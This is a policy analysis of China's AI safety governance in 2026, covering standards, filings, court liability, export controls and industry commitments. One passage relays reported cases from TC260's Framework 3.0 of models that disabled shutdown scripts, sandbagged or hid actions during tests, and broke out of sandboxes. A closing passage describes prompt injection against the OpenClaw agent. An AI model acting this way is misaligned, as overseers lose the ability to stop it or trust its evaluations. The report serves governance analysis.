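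Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules. It seems right about the influence, but the claim about holding back has become less accurate since April 2026, when the CAC and other departments issued binding rules on companion chatbots. The government can still write a rule with penalties when it is worried enough about a product.

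### What regulators have enforced

If regulators treat a failure to meet a recommended standard as a breach of another rule, lists of penalties will not mention the standard. The lack of fines for breaking GB/T 45654-2025 is therefore poor evidence that regulators ignore it.

The enforcement that officials announce mostly concerns visible content and conduct. The total of more than 14,000 products from the CAC's 2026 campaign does not show how many had failed a safety test. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* for February 2026 lists action by cyberspace authorities against false information that lacked AI labels, and five unfair competition cases involving AI that the market regulator published. Binding rules cover labelling and unfair competition, so authorities could take these actions even if recommended standards had no force.

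The better evidence comes from Bit Wise, whose interviewees described repeated rounds of fine-tuning before filing. Regulators clearly hold back services whose content they dislike, but it is much less clear whether they insist on each number in the standard.

Outsiders can't settle this, because companies submit their assessment reports privately and the CAC does not publish them. Its public notices list the services that have completed filing. If Lantern is on the list, a reader knows that officials accepted it, but not whether it refused 95% or 99% of the forbidden questions, whether officials let a weak result pass, or whether they asked about dangers outside the standard. Supervision could therefore be either stricter or laxer than the texts require.

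Companies have not filled the gap. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not disclose the evaluations. Z.ai answered the survey that the Future of Life Institute sent developers for its 2026 index, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

### What courts make of standards

Courts can give a voluntary standard some force by treating a departure from it as evidence of carelessness. China's highest court addressed AI liability on 7 September 2026 in *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), which contains 24 articles on how lower courts should handle AI disputes. A member of the court's adjudication committee calls the opinion a normative document in People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). A normative document is weaker than a judicial interpretation, which judges can cite as the legal basis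 for a ruling.

Under Article 3, a person harmed by AI must normally show that someone was at fault, unless a statute provides for stricter liability. Judges should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, how great the potential risks were, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. Compliance with national standards is not on the list, but a company could offer it as evidence of the measures it took. An injured person could cite a missing test as evidence that the company took too few.

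孙 (2026), a legal scholar and vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes in *规则转译* that self-driving cars and other physical AI products fall under product liability, where the main issue is whether the product was defective. Generative AI mostly produces information, so 孙 writes that its providers are liable only if they were at fault. Providers owe a higher level of care in medical or financial uses because the risk is higher, but a claimant must still prove fault.

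A case at the Hangzhou Internet Court illustrates how a judge may measure that care. As the lawyer Liang recounts, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot insisted it was right, "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was not, and invited the user to sue. The user sued and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court found the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong.

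If courts judge companies by industry practice, a recommended standard can shape the law even if nobody cites it. Once most providers test their chatbots in the way the standard describes, a provider that doesn't will look careless. But the same reasoning could protect companies from claims about more serious risks. If hardly any developers test whether their models help with biological weapons, a company that skipped such tests could argue that it followed industry practice.

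Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results, as Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. People's Court Daily mentions another "hallucination" case, in which the provider was liable for an invented criminal accusation. Article 7 of the new opinion gives courts a common rule for content that damages someone's reputation or privacy. A provider is liable for such content if the victim notifies it and it doesn't promptly take measures such as stopping the output. This duty begins only after a harmful answer, so it does little to enforce testing before launch.

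The opinion's rules on evidence may give companies a stronger reason to follow the standard. According to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), a developer that denies copyright infringement must produce evidence of where its training data came from and how it trained the model. More generally, 孙 explains that if a party refuses without good reason to produce electronic records it holds, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. Under GB/T 45654-2025, companies should keep records of their data sources. A company that did not keep them might escape any penalty from the CAC but later lose a lawsuit because it had no records to show. The same rules could bring parts of a confidential assessment before a judge, but only if someone sues over a harm to which the assessment is relevant.

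The court has also made it easier for developers that train on public web pages to meet the standard's strictest rule, which requires consent or another legal basis when training data includes personal information. Under Article 6 of the opinion, judges should generally not treat the reasonable use of lawfully public personal information for training as an infringement unless the person has clearly refused. Uses with a major effect on someone's rights still need consent wherever the law requires it.

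Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that where no safety standard applied, Chinese courts have judged new driving technology by what a consumer could reasonably expect from the advertising, the manual and the warnings. A court in Taizhou, for instance, found that an automatic braking system was not defective because the manual had explained which targets it could miss. From 2027, the mandatory standard on driver assistance will give judges a fixed requirement to compare a car with, but they have no equivalent for a language model's dangerous capabilities.

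The court's leaders want liability to make providers more careful, but they also want to leave room for mistakes. In March 2026 the court's president told the legislature that judges had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation" (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) explains that judges should weigh a developer's safety-compliance measures and disclosures, and may excuse those who share free open-source code modules and publicly explain their functions and risks. This gives open-source developers a reason to follow safety guidance, but the provision is in the opinion's section on intellectual property and may not help in a case about physical harm.

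### Unenforced texts and company promises

The Future of Life Institute says in its appendix that it is "not obvious" whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force, which are common in China. The institute left that judgment to its reviewers.

There are reasons to expect the Chinese texts to have more influence on companies. The bodies that write them also influence permits, subsidies and government contracts, and a company that needs a filing for its next model has good reason to stay on good terms with the CAC. A draft may soon become a rule, so complying early can save money. A company also can't rewrite a government text when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its own pledge to pause development.

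On the other hand, when a company publishes a promise, employees, journalists and customers can compare its conduct with what it said. A Chinese developer that ignores a draft or the Governance Framework breaks no promise of its own. Governments also abandon commitments, or at least leave them out of the next version, as happened to TC260's advice on long-term risks.

No study has compared how well companies follow state documents with how well they follow their own policies. GB/T 45654-2025 deserves more weight than a company promise on the subjects that officials test before launch. But when nobody checks compliance with drafts and guidance, there is no good reason to assume that companies follow them better than their own policies just because the state issued them. If the CAC published even anonymized results from its filings, outsiders could see whether companies go beyond the tests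 they have to pass.

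## Do China's state rules cover catastrophic risks?

Chinese developers must test their chatbots before launch, but no binding national rule requires them to check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or whether it could escape its developer's control. Several official texts discuss these dangers, but most are guidance, and the newest binding measure concerns exports. Outsiders would therefore learn little about catastrophic risk even if the CAC published every filing result.

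Some Chinese developers have relied on the state to address catastrophic risks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai failing grades on both risk assessment and existential safety, and the report called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity". That criticism would be unfair if the state's rules did what a frontier safety framework does, which is to name dangerous capabilities, require tests for them, set thresholds and attach safeguards to each threshold.

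### What the 31 risks leave out

The 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025 are the closest thing to a list of required tests. The table shows which of them most resemble the dangers that company frameworks cover.

| Danger | Nearest entries among the 31 | What a developer can leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Terrorism or extremism; harm to health; other illegal content | Whether the model can help a novice make a known weapon |
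| Large cyberattacks | Harm to national security; other illegal content | Whether the model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities |
| Loss of control | None | Whether the model resists shutdown, deceives testers or copies itself |
| Automated AI research | None | Whether the model can speed up the development of its successors |
| Harmful manipulation | False and harmful information | Whether the model can talk people into acting against their own interests |

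The nearest entries offer some protection. If Lantern, the imaginary chatbot from Guangzhou, explained how to make a nerve agent, a tester would surely mark the answer as unacceptable. But the company doesn't have to ask the question. If it added 20 questions about weapons to its bank of 2,000, a random test of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and ten dangerous answers would lower Lantern's score by one percentage point. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but even one good set of instructions for a weapon could be too many.

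The list also differs from a frontier safety framework in that its entries describe bad content in training data and answers, while a framework measures what a model can do. Two chatbots that refuse every question about pathogens would get the same score, even if one has little biology knowledge and the other could guide a novice through the laboratory work. The second would be far more dangerous if someone removed its safety training or found a way around it.

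The standard's numerical thresholds are pass marks for a model's answers, so Zhang and colleagues seem too generous in reading them as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. The thresholds do show that regulators are prepared to set a number and make companies meet it, and such a number could one day apply to a dangerous capability.

The word *anquan* in the Chinese title can mean either safety or security. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, rather than sabotage or deliberate abuse, such as using a model to make a weapon.

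### The passage on long-term risks

The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), did mention such abuse. Its general provisions told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It also told them to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on dangers such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

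This duty was weak even in 2024. A model's pass rate was based on the document's list of 31 risks, which did not include the long-term ones, so a company could comply by claiming to have paid attention to them.

TC260 dropped the passage from the 2025 standard along with the whole chapter of general provisions. The new standard tells companies to look for backdoors that attackers may have planted in their models, but a model can be dangerous without a backdoor.

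The drafters probably knew about extreme risks when they made the change. Two of the standard's main drafters, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, contributed to an article in *Science* that, according to AI Safety in China, noted the possibility of "extreme risks" from misuse of open-source models and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. Perhaps the drafters wanted only requirements that an official could check, and had no agreed test for self-replication. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which have to pass the standard's tests, also helped to draft it.

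### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Most of what TC260 says about catastrophic risks is in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it first issued in September 2024 and has updated every September since. Zhang and colleagues found that the first two versions include both main routes to catastrophe. One is the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, including through the knowledge a model can give malicious people. The other is loss of human control, in which an AI evades its creators and gathers resources for itself. TC260 also acknowledges in the Framework that people can misuse open-source models.

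Version 2.0 of the Framework, from 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governance principles and called for broader agreement on how to address this risk jointly.

The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more direct. Its preface states that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help make better AI systems. TC260 wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. The governance principles include a promise to act promptly against risks to human survival and development. Another principle commits China to "actively study" shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, but does not set those rules.

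The new version also describes loss of control in terms an engineer could investigate. A model pursuing a task may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour gives reported examples:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script meant to shut them down.
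- Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- In some cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of their isolated environment and into real systems outside it.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its safety test results harder to trust. Unreliable test results also affect the filing procedure. If a model can detect when officials are testing it, a good score in the provincial office's tests may not predict how it behaves with the public.

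Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks that result from either misuse or loss of control. Attackers can now tell AI in ordinary language to carry out complex operations. An agent working towards a legitimate goal may also decide by itself to attack a computer system, which in serious cases could lead to large-scale incidents without warning.

This description of threats compares well with those in many company frameworks. Version 3.0 also has guidelines for model developers, so it addresses the period before launch, which the Interim Measures mostly miss. But its risk grading suits applications better than models. It grades an AI system by the setting it is used in, its intelligence and its scale of use. A medical chatbot with millions of users would rank high on setting and scale. An unreleased model that can hack well has hardly any users and no fixed setting, but a company framework might already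 require strict protection for it.

On the day TC260 released version 3.0, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers' warnings of human extinction had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. Version 3.0 supports that account of Chinese officials' concerns, but it is only guidance.

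### Emergency plans and the Cybersecurity Law

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang et al.). Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that the country needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

TC260's emergency response guidelines, published on 22 September 2025, turned part of this into instructions for providers. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover harmful content, data security and cyberattacks on AI services. Companies should form response teams, run drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. During an emergency, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model.

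The newsletter's example of the most severe grade of incident is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. For the next grade down, it gives a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The guidelines count a model's sharing of hacking techniques, a danger that frontier frameworks also cover, as a content incident. They do not mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons.

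The guidelines offer good ways to limit the damage from a disaster but have little to prevent the worst ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this distinction with fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, and fire escapes, which limit the losses once a fire has started. A company that has practised shutting down a service would be better prepared for almost any disaster, but suspending a chatbot that has already taught someone to make a pathogen does not remove that person's knowledge.

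The amended Cybersecurity Law's article on AI imposes no duties on developers and does not directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

### Commerce Ministry Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It includes numerical thresholds for large models and imposes a duty that is already in force.

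The ministries propose adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment on the draft list until 15 November. The proposed bans and licensing requirements do not yet apply, but since the day of the announcement companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the list. This duty also covers exports already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

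荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗, sets out the thresholds. The core technology of a large model would face export restrictions if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model.
- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

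The first two thresholds can give quite different results. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model that uses all 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^26

But many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. If a model with 2 trillion parameters used 50 billion of them for each token, it would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach the same amount of computing. It could therefore meet the parameter threshold with far less training than it would need to meet the computing threshold.

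According to 荣, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it would meet the third condition because it ranks in the world's top ten. However, the announcement excludes technology that is already public, and DeepSeek has published the model's weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so that exemption doesn't apply to it.

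Agents have separate thresholds. One covers planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 linked steps and complete at least 90% of the subtasks. Another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. These thresholds resemble the capability thresholds in a company framework more closely than anything in GB/T 45654-2025 does. But they measure general competence, so both an agent that organises conferences and one that breaks into power stations could meet them.

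The government does give safety reasons for its proposed export controls. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订〈中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录〉答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson warned that malicious groups could use AI-driven malware technology against critical infrastructure, and spoke of keeping AI under human control. The draft catalogue would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Keeping such technology from attackers is a recognisable safety measure, and company frameworks protect model weights for the same reason.

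The rest of the scheme fits that purpose poorly. Suppose Lantern's developer builds a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters that is very good at designing pathogens. If it licenses the model to a foreign company, it must register the parties, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price, but the listed information does not include a safety test. If it sells foreign customers access through an API, the model falls outside the planned controls, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订〈中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录〉* (2026). Xinhua also reports that releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence. The company could therefore get a licence more easily for releasing the dangerous model to everyone than for licensing it to one foreign company. Inside China, it could use and sell the model as before.

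The thresholds make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the deal in April 2026. A change of ownership or control to a foreign party is now one of the events that require registration.

Registration is a binding duty, but it is hard to call it a safety obligation when all it requires is filling in a form about a transfer. The proposed ban on exporting malware technology is closer to one, since withholding the technology is itself the safeguard, but it is still a draft. It is similarly unclear whether American export orders count as safety obligations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June order that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving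 foreigners its Mythos and Fable models. The US government had revoked the order by early July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

### The position in December 2026

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June, found that no binding national rule or standard in China addressed frontier risks. This is slightly overstated, because Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids providers to endanger other people's health or produce illegal content, and a chatbot that taught its users to make nerve gas would presumably breach it. But Article 4 is a general ban on harmful output, and the institute was right in the narrower sense that no binding national rule or standard required providers to measure dangerous capabilities before launch.

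That still appears to be right in December. Since June, TC260 has published a new Governance Framework and a draft standard for grading AI applications, but neither is binding. The Supreme People's Court has told judges how to handle lawsuits over harm that has already happened. The new rules on companion chatbots deal with a different problem. Announcement No. 48 comes closest to an exception, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model or make it safer.

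Chinese officials set out plans for more AI rules in early November, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an online digest of press reports. The plans include laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for the whole life of a system. According to the digest, the rules would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and some accounts placed the plans among the most comprehensive efforts anywhere to stop AI from escaping human control.

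A second-hand digest is weak evidence for so large a claim, and it gives neither a draft text nor a date. The mention of development may matter most, because a standard that applied while a company was still training a model could cover dangers that arise before any filing. Whether it did would depend on which risks it listed and whether a binding law backed it.

On 24 November the market regulator announced that China was working with other countries on an international standard for responding to the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) calls it the first proposed international standard on governing generative AI. The regulator named two risks, deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data. Both are serious, but neither is one of the catastrophic risks that company frameworks mainly address.

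### A proposal to require frontier safety frameworks

Zhang and colleagues think China could use its existing institutions to close the gap. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain a "frontier safety policy", their term for a frontier safety framework. One co-author, Geng Hong of Fudan University, appears to have helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, since the standard lists both that name and the university.

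The argument starts from China's Emergency Response Law, which divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. In the first phase, a developer would announce which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which results would trigger a stronger response and which safeguards would follow. In the second, it would run those tests at set intervals. A framework of this kind would therefore be familiar to Chinese officials as a type of emergency plan.

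Regulators could enforce the requirement through the filing procedure. If a filing required a frontier safety framework, Lantern's developer would have to submit one with its security assessment. In it, the developer might promise to test whether the model can help novices with pathogens and, if the result passed a threshold, to keep the model off the market until certain safeguards worked. The CAC could then refuse a filing number if the company had skipped the test or ignored the result. The framework would have the same practical force as the pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025 have now.

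Regulators could draw on existing work to set the thresholds. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The framework pairs it with existing tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. The framework is a non-binding proposal to developers, but it shows that Chinese specialists can provide the kind of detail that the state's texts lack.

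The European Union has connected such a document to the law. Zhang and colleagues describe its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary, but which companies can sign to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The code covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must write a safety framework before they put a model on the market, define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier. In China, Article 17 and GB/T 45654-2025 already connect a binding duty to a voluntary standard in much the same way, but for everyday harms.

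Zhang and colleagues expect the proposal to supply only part of the first two phases of the four-phase system, so the government would still need plans for responding to and recovering from a catastrophe. They also limit the proposal to frontier generative AI, and acknowledge that much technical work remains before the system can handle AI emergencies.

A company that sets its own thresholds can set them too high, and an official without the right expertise may not notice. The CAC would have to train reviewers or borrow them from institutions such as CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory. If the frameworks stayed as confidential as today's assessments, outside experts could not point out the weak ones.

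Timing may be the hardest problem, because a company can use a model internally for months before launching it. A filing condition would cover those months only if regulators also asked for proof that the company had followed its framework during development. If the company never planned to release the model, it would not file at all, so the condition would not apply.

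## What do industry alliances ask of their members?

China's filing procedure doesn't cover models that a company keeps in-house, but companies can promise to manage the dangers of those models themselves, alone or together. In an industry alliance, companies agree on common promises, often with universities and research institutes. Signing is voluntary, like writing a company policy, but a signatory can't change the text alone afterwards. Alliances usually can't fine anyone, so a signatory that breaks its promises mainly risks its reputation.

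### The AIIA commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), or AIIA, on 24 December 2024. They were:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business)
- the language-model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI
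- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- the security company 360
- China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign.

The signatories made six commitments:

1. Name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic" risk baselines, and manage risk throughout development and deployment.
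2. Have experts red-team each model before its release or update, which means attacking it as an adversary would to find its weaknesses.
3. Protect training data from poisoning, and users' data from unauthorised access.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, test them for security holes and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about each model's capabilities, limitations and risks.
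6. Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings.

As written, these promises fill two gaps in the state rules. The first commitment applies while a company is still developing a model, months before any filing. It also calls for "appropriate" safety measures when a company open-sources a model, which the Interim Measures don't mention.

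But the commitments are worded so loosely that a company could hardly break them. The signatories promise to test their models, but not to act on any particular result. The text has no list of dangerous capabilities, no deadlines, no inspector and no penalties. For large models, the testing should focus on general reasoning and on performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests mostly concern whether a product works reliably. If Lantern's developer had signed and its red team found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the testing commitment would not stop the company from releasing it. The "risk baselines" come closest to thresholds, but each company sets its own and need not publish them.

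Zhang and colleagues quote the testing commitment differently, as a promise to "conduct safety assessments" before launch and to keep testing throughout a model's life, including "alignment checks". Those words are not in the alliance's English text, or in the Chinese wording of the same commitment that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published in 2025. The alliance's weaker wording is therefore safer to rely on.

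CAICT set its own deadline, asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as their safety teams and test datasets, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged companies to share how they evaluate risk. By July, eighteen companies had disclosed their practices, CAICT reports, and a public website now summarises 43 of those practices. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found the summaries "relatively generic", with little detail about any single company.

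The follow-up got most signatories to write something down, but that doesn't show they tested their models well. In a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. The other ten did not necessarily break the AIIA commitments, because the transparency commitment doesn't mention test results.

### The July 2025 version

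A new version came out at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem set up to test models itself.

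CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments and adds a seventh, on international cooperation and public education. The sixth now includes a promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. That seems plausible, because CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the text does not name any of these weapons or define a high-risk scenario.

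The revision also removed the 2024 instruction for companies to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and it no longer mentions those elements or technologies. Overall, the commitments became a little stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek accepted the new version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that the company was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI reports that a website run by CAICT and AIIA showed five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joining the original seventeen, which would include DeepSeek.

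Both accounts could be right. In January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories to the December 2024 commitments. It described the CnAISDA text separately without saying who had signed it, and that text lists no companies. DeepSeek therefore seems to have kept its name on the December 2024 commitments, but there is no good evidence that it endorsed the CnAISDA text. This matters little in practice, since the CnAISDA text adds so few duties.

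### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are considerably more demanding. The British and South Korean governments arranged them, and sixteen companies signed on the first day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more joined later. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. All three also signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024.

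| | AIIA, December 2024 | CnAISDA, July 2025 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming before a release or update | Same | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Thresholds | "Realistic" risk baselines | Same | Thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable |
| If safeguards can't make a model safe enough | Not specified | Not specified | Do not develop or deploy it |
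| Publication | Safety measures; the model's capabilities, limitations and risks | Same | A safety framework |
| Chinese signatories | 17 at first, 22 by January 2026 | Unclear | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI |

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concludes from shared wording that the Seoul text probably inspired AIIA's. The Chinese commitments go further on data security, infrastructure and open-source releases, but they leave out the red lines central to Seoul. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and wanted to show that it was not overregulating. AIIA kept the parts of Seoul that are easiest to promise, such as appointing a safety team, which is far less demanding than agreeing to cancel a model.

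None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published the promised framework by December 2025, and Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026. Five of the seventeen other signatories had not published one by December 2025 either. The only consequences seem to have been criticism and poor grades. DeepSeek never signed the commitments but has published its own risk policy.

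### Is AIIA an industry body or part of the state?

Industry pledges are harder to separate from government rules in China than in most countries, because AIIA depends so heavily on CAICT, and therefore on the industry ministry, MIIT. CAICT drafted the 2024 commitments and serves as the alliance's secretariat, and Yu heads CAICT and is also AIIA's secretary-general. Singer describes the alliance as "guided by" the ministry. The text of the 2025 version lists CAICT as the initiative's leader, and an official of China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that CnAISDA had government support.

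AIIA's work has also shaped law before. New America's *Translation* (2019) records that the alliance, founded in 2017, published a draft pledge on self-discipline for public comment in May 2019. According to Singer, recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA pledge may therefore be agreeing to something the state will require in a few years.

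The commitments are still voluntary. Moonshot's absence suggests that a leading developer can decline, and at least four of the 22 signatories were not among the companies that disclosed their practices. The CAC, not MIIT, decides who may launch a chatbot, and nothing in the filing procedure depends on signing. A company might feel pressure to please MIIT by signing, since the ministry shapes industrial policy and technical standards, but it has no legal duty to sign. It makes sense to class the commitments as alliance obligations with state backing.

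The nearest American counterpart is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded themselves and which Meta and Amazon later joined. According to Zhang and colleagues, its members have agreed to share information about risks and safety. CAICT adds that they have set up a process for disclosing vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and exchange examples from red-teaming. If one member finds a way around its model's safeguards, for example, the others can check whether their own models have the same weakness. The agreement covers information sharing, so a member's duty to test a model or hold it back comes from its own framework or from state law. CAICT would like something similar in China, where it says vulnerability information is scattered among companies with no common platform for sharing it. It has started to build a database of AI vulnerabilities.

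### CAICT's safety evaluations

CAICT also tests models with its AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched in 2024 through AIIA with more than 30 other organisations. It has built up over a million test items. The first version covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that version 2.0 of the benchmark, from February 2026, adds agents, the use of AI in particular industries, and "frontier safety". This last category includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, so it is much closer to a company safety framework than the national standard's list of 31 risks is.

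But CAICT does not yet test for everything on its list. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, describes the first round of the year. Chinese companies could register for tests in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise results. Ding picked out tests concerning code-writing models, development platforms, AI smartphones and automated testing by agents. Concordia AI notes that the categories for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark, and that it is unclear when CAICT will test for the rest.

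The published results can be revealing, but they are mostly anonymous. Of the fifteen code-writing models that CAICT assessed in July 2025, nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. American developers examine a similar question in uplift studies, so Chinese testers clearly can measure dangerous capabilities. In early results for 2026, agents that run on personal devices rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks.

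When CAICT leaves out the names, customers can't avoid the weak models and the developers face little public pressure to fix them. Developers can also choose not to register. The evaluations are therefore a voluntary service, and they become a safety obligation only if some other rule or promise requires a company to take part.

Another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is building a rival benchmark. In July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help, saying existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard also has 31 risks in five groups, so the benchmark will probably help companies prepare for filing but do little about catastrophic risk.

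### AIIA's warning about OpenClaw

In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's behalf without constant supervision, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. It could also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page and leak data.

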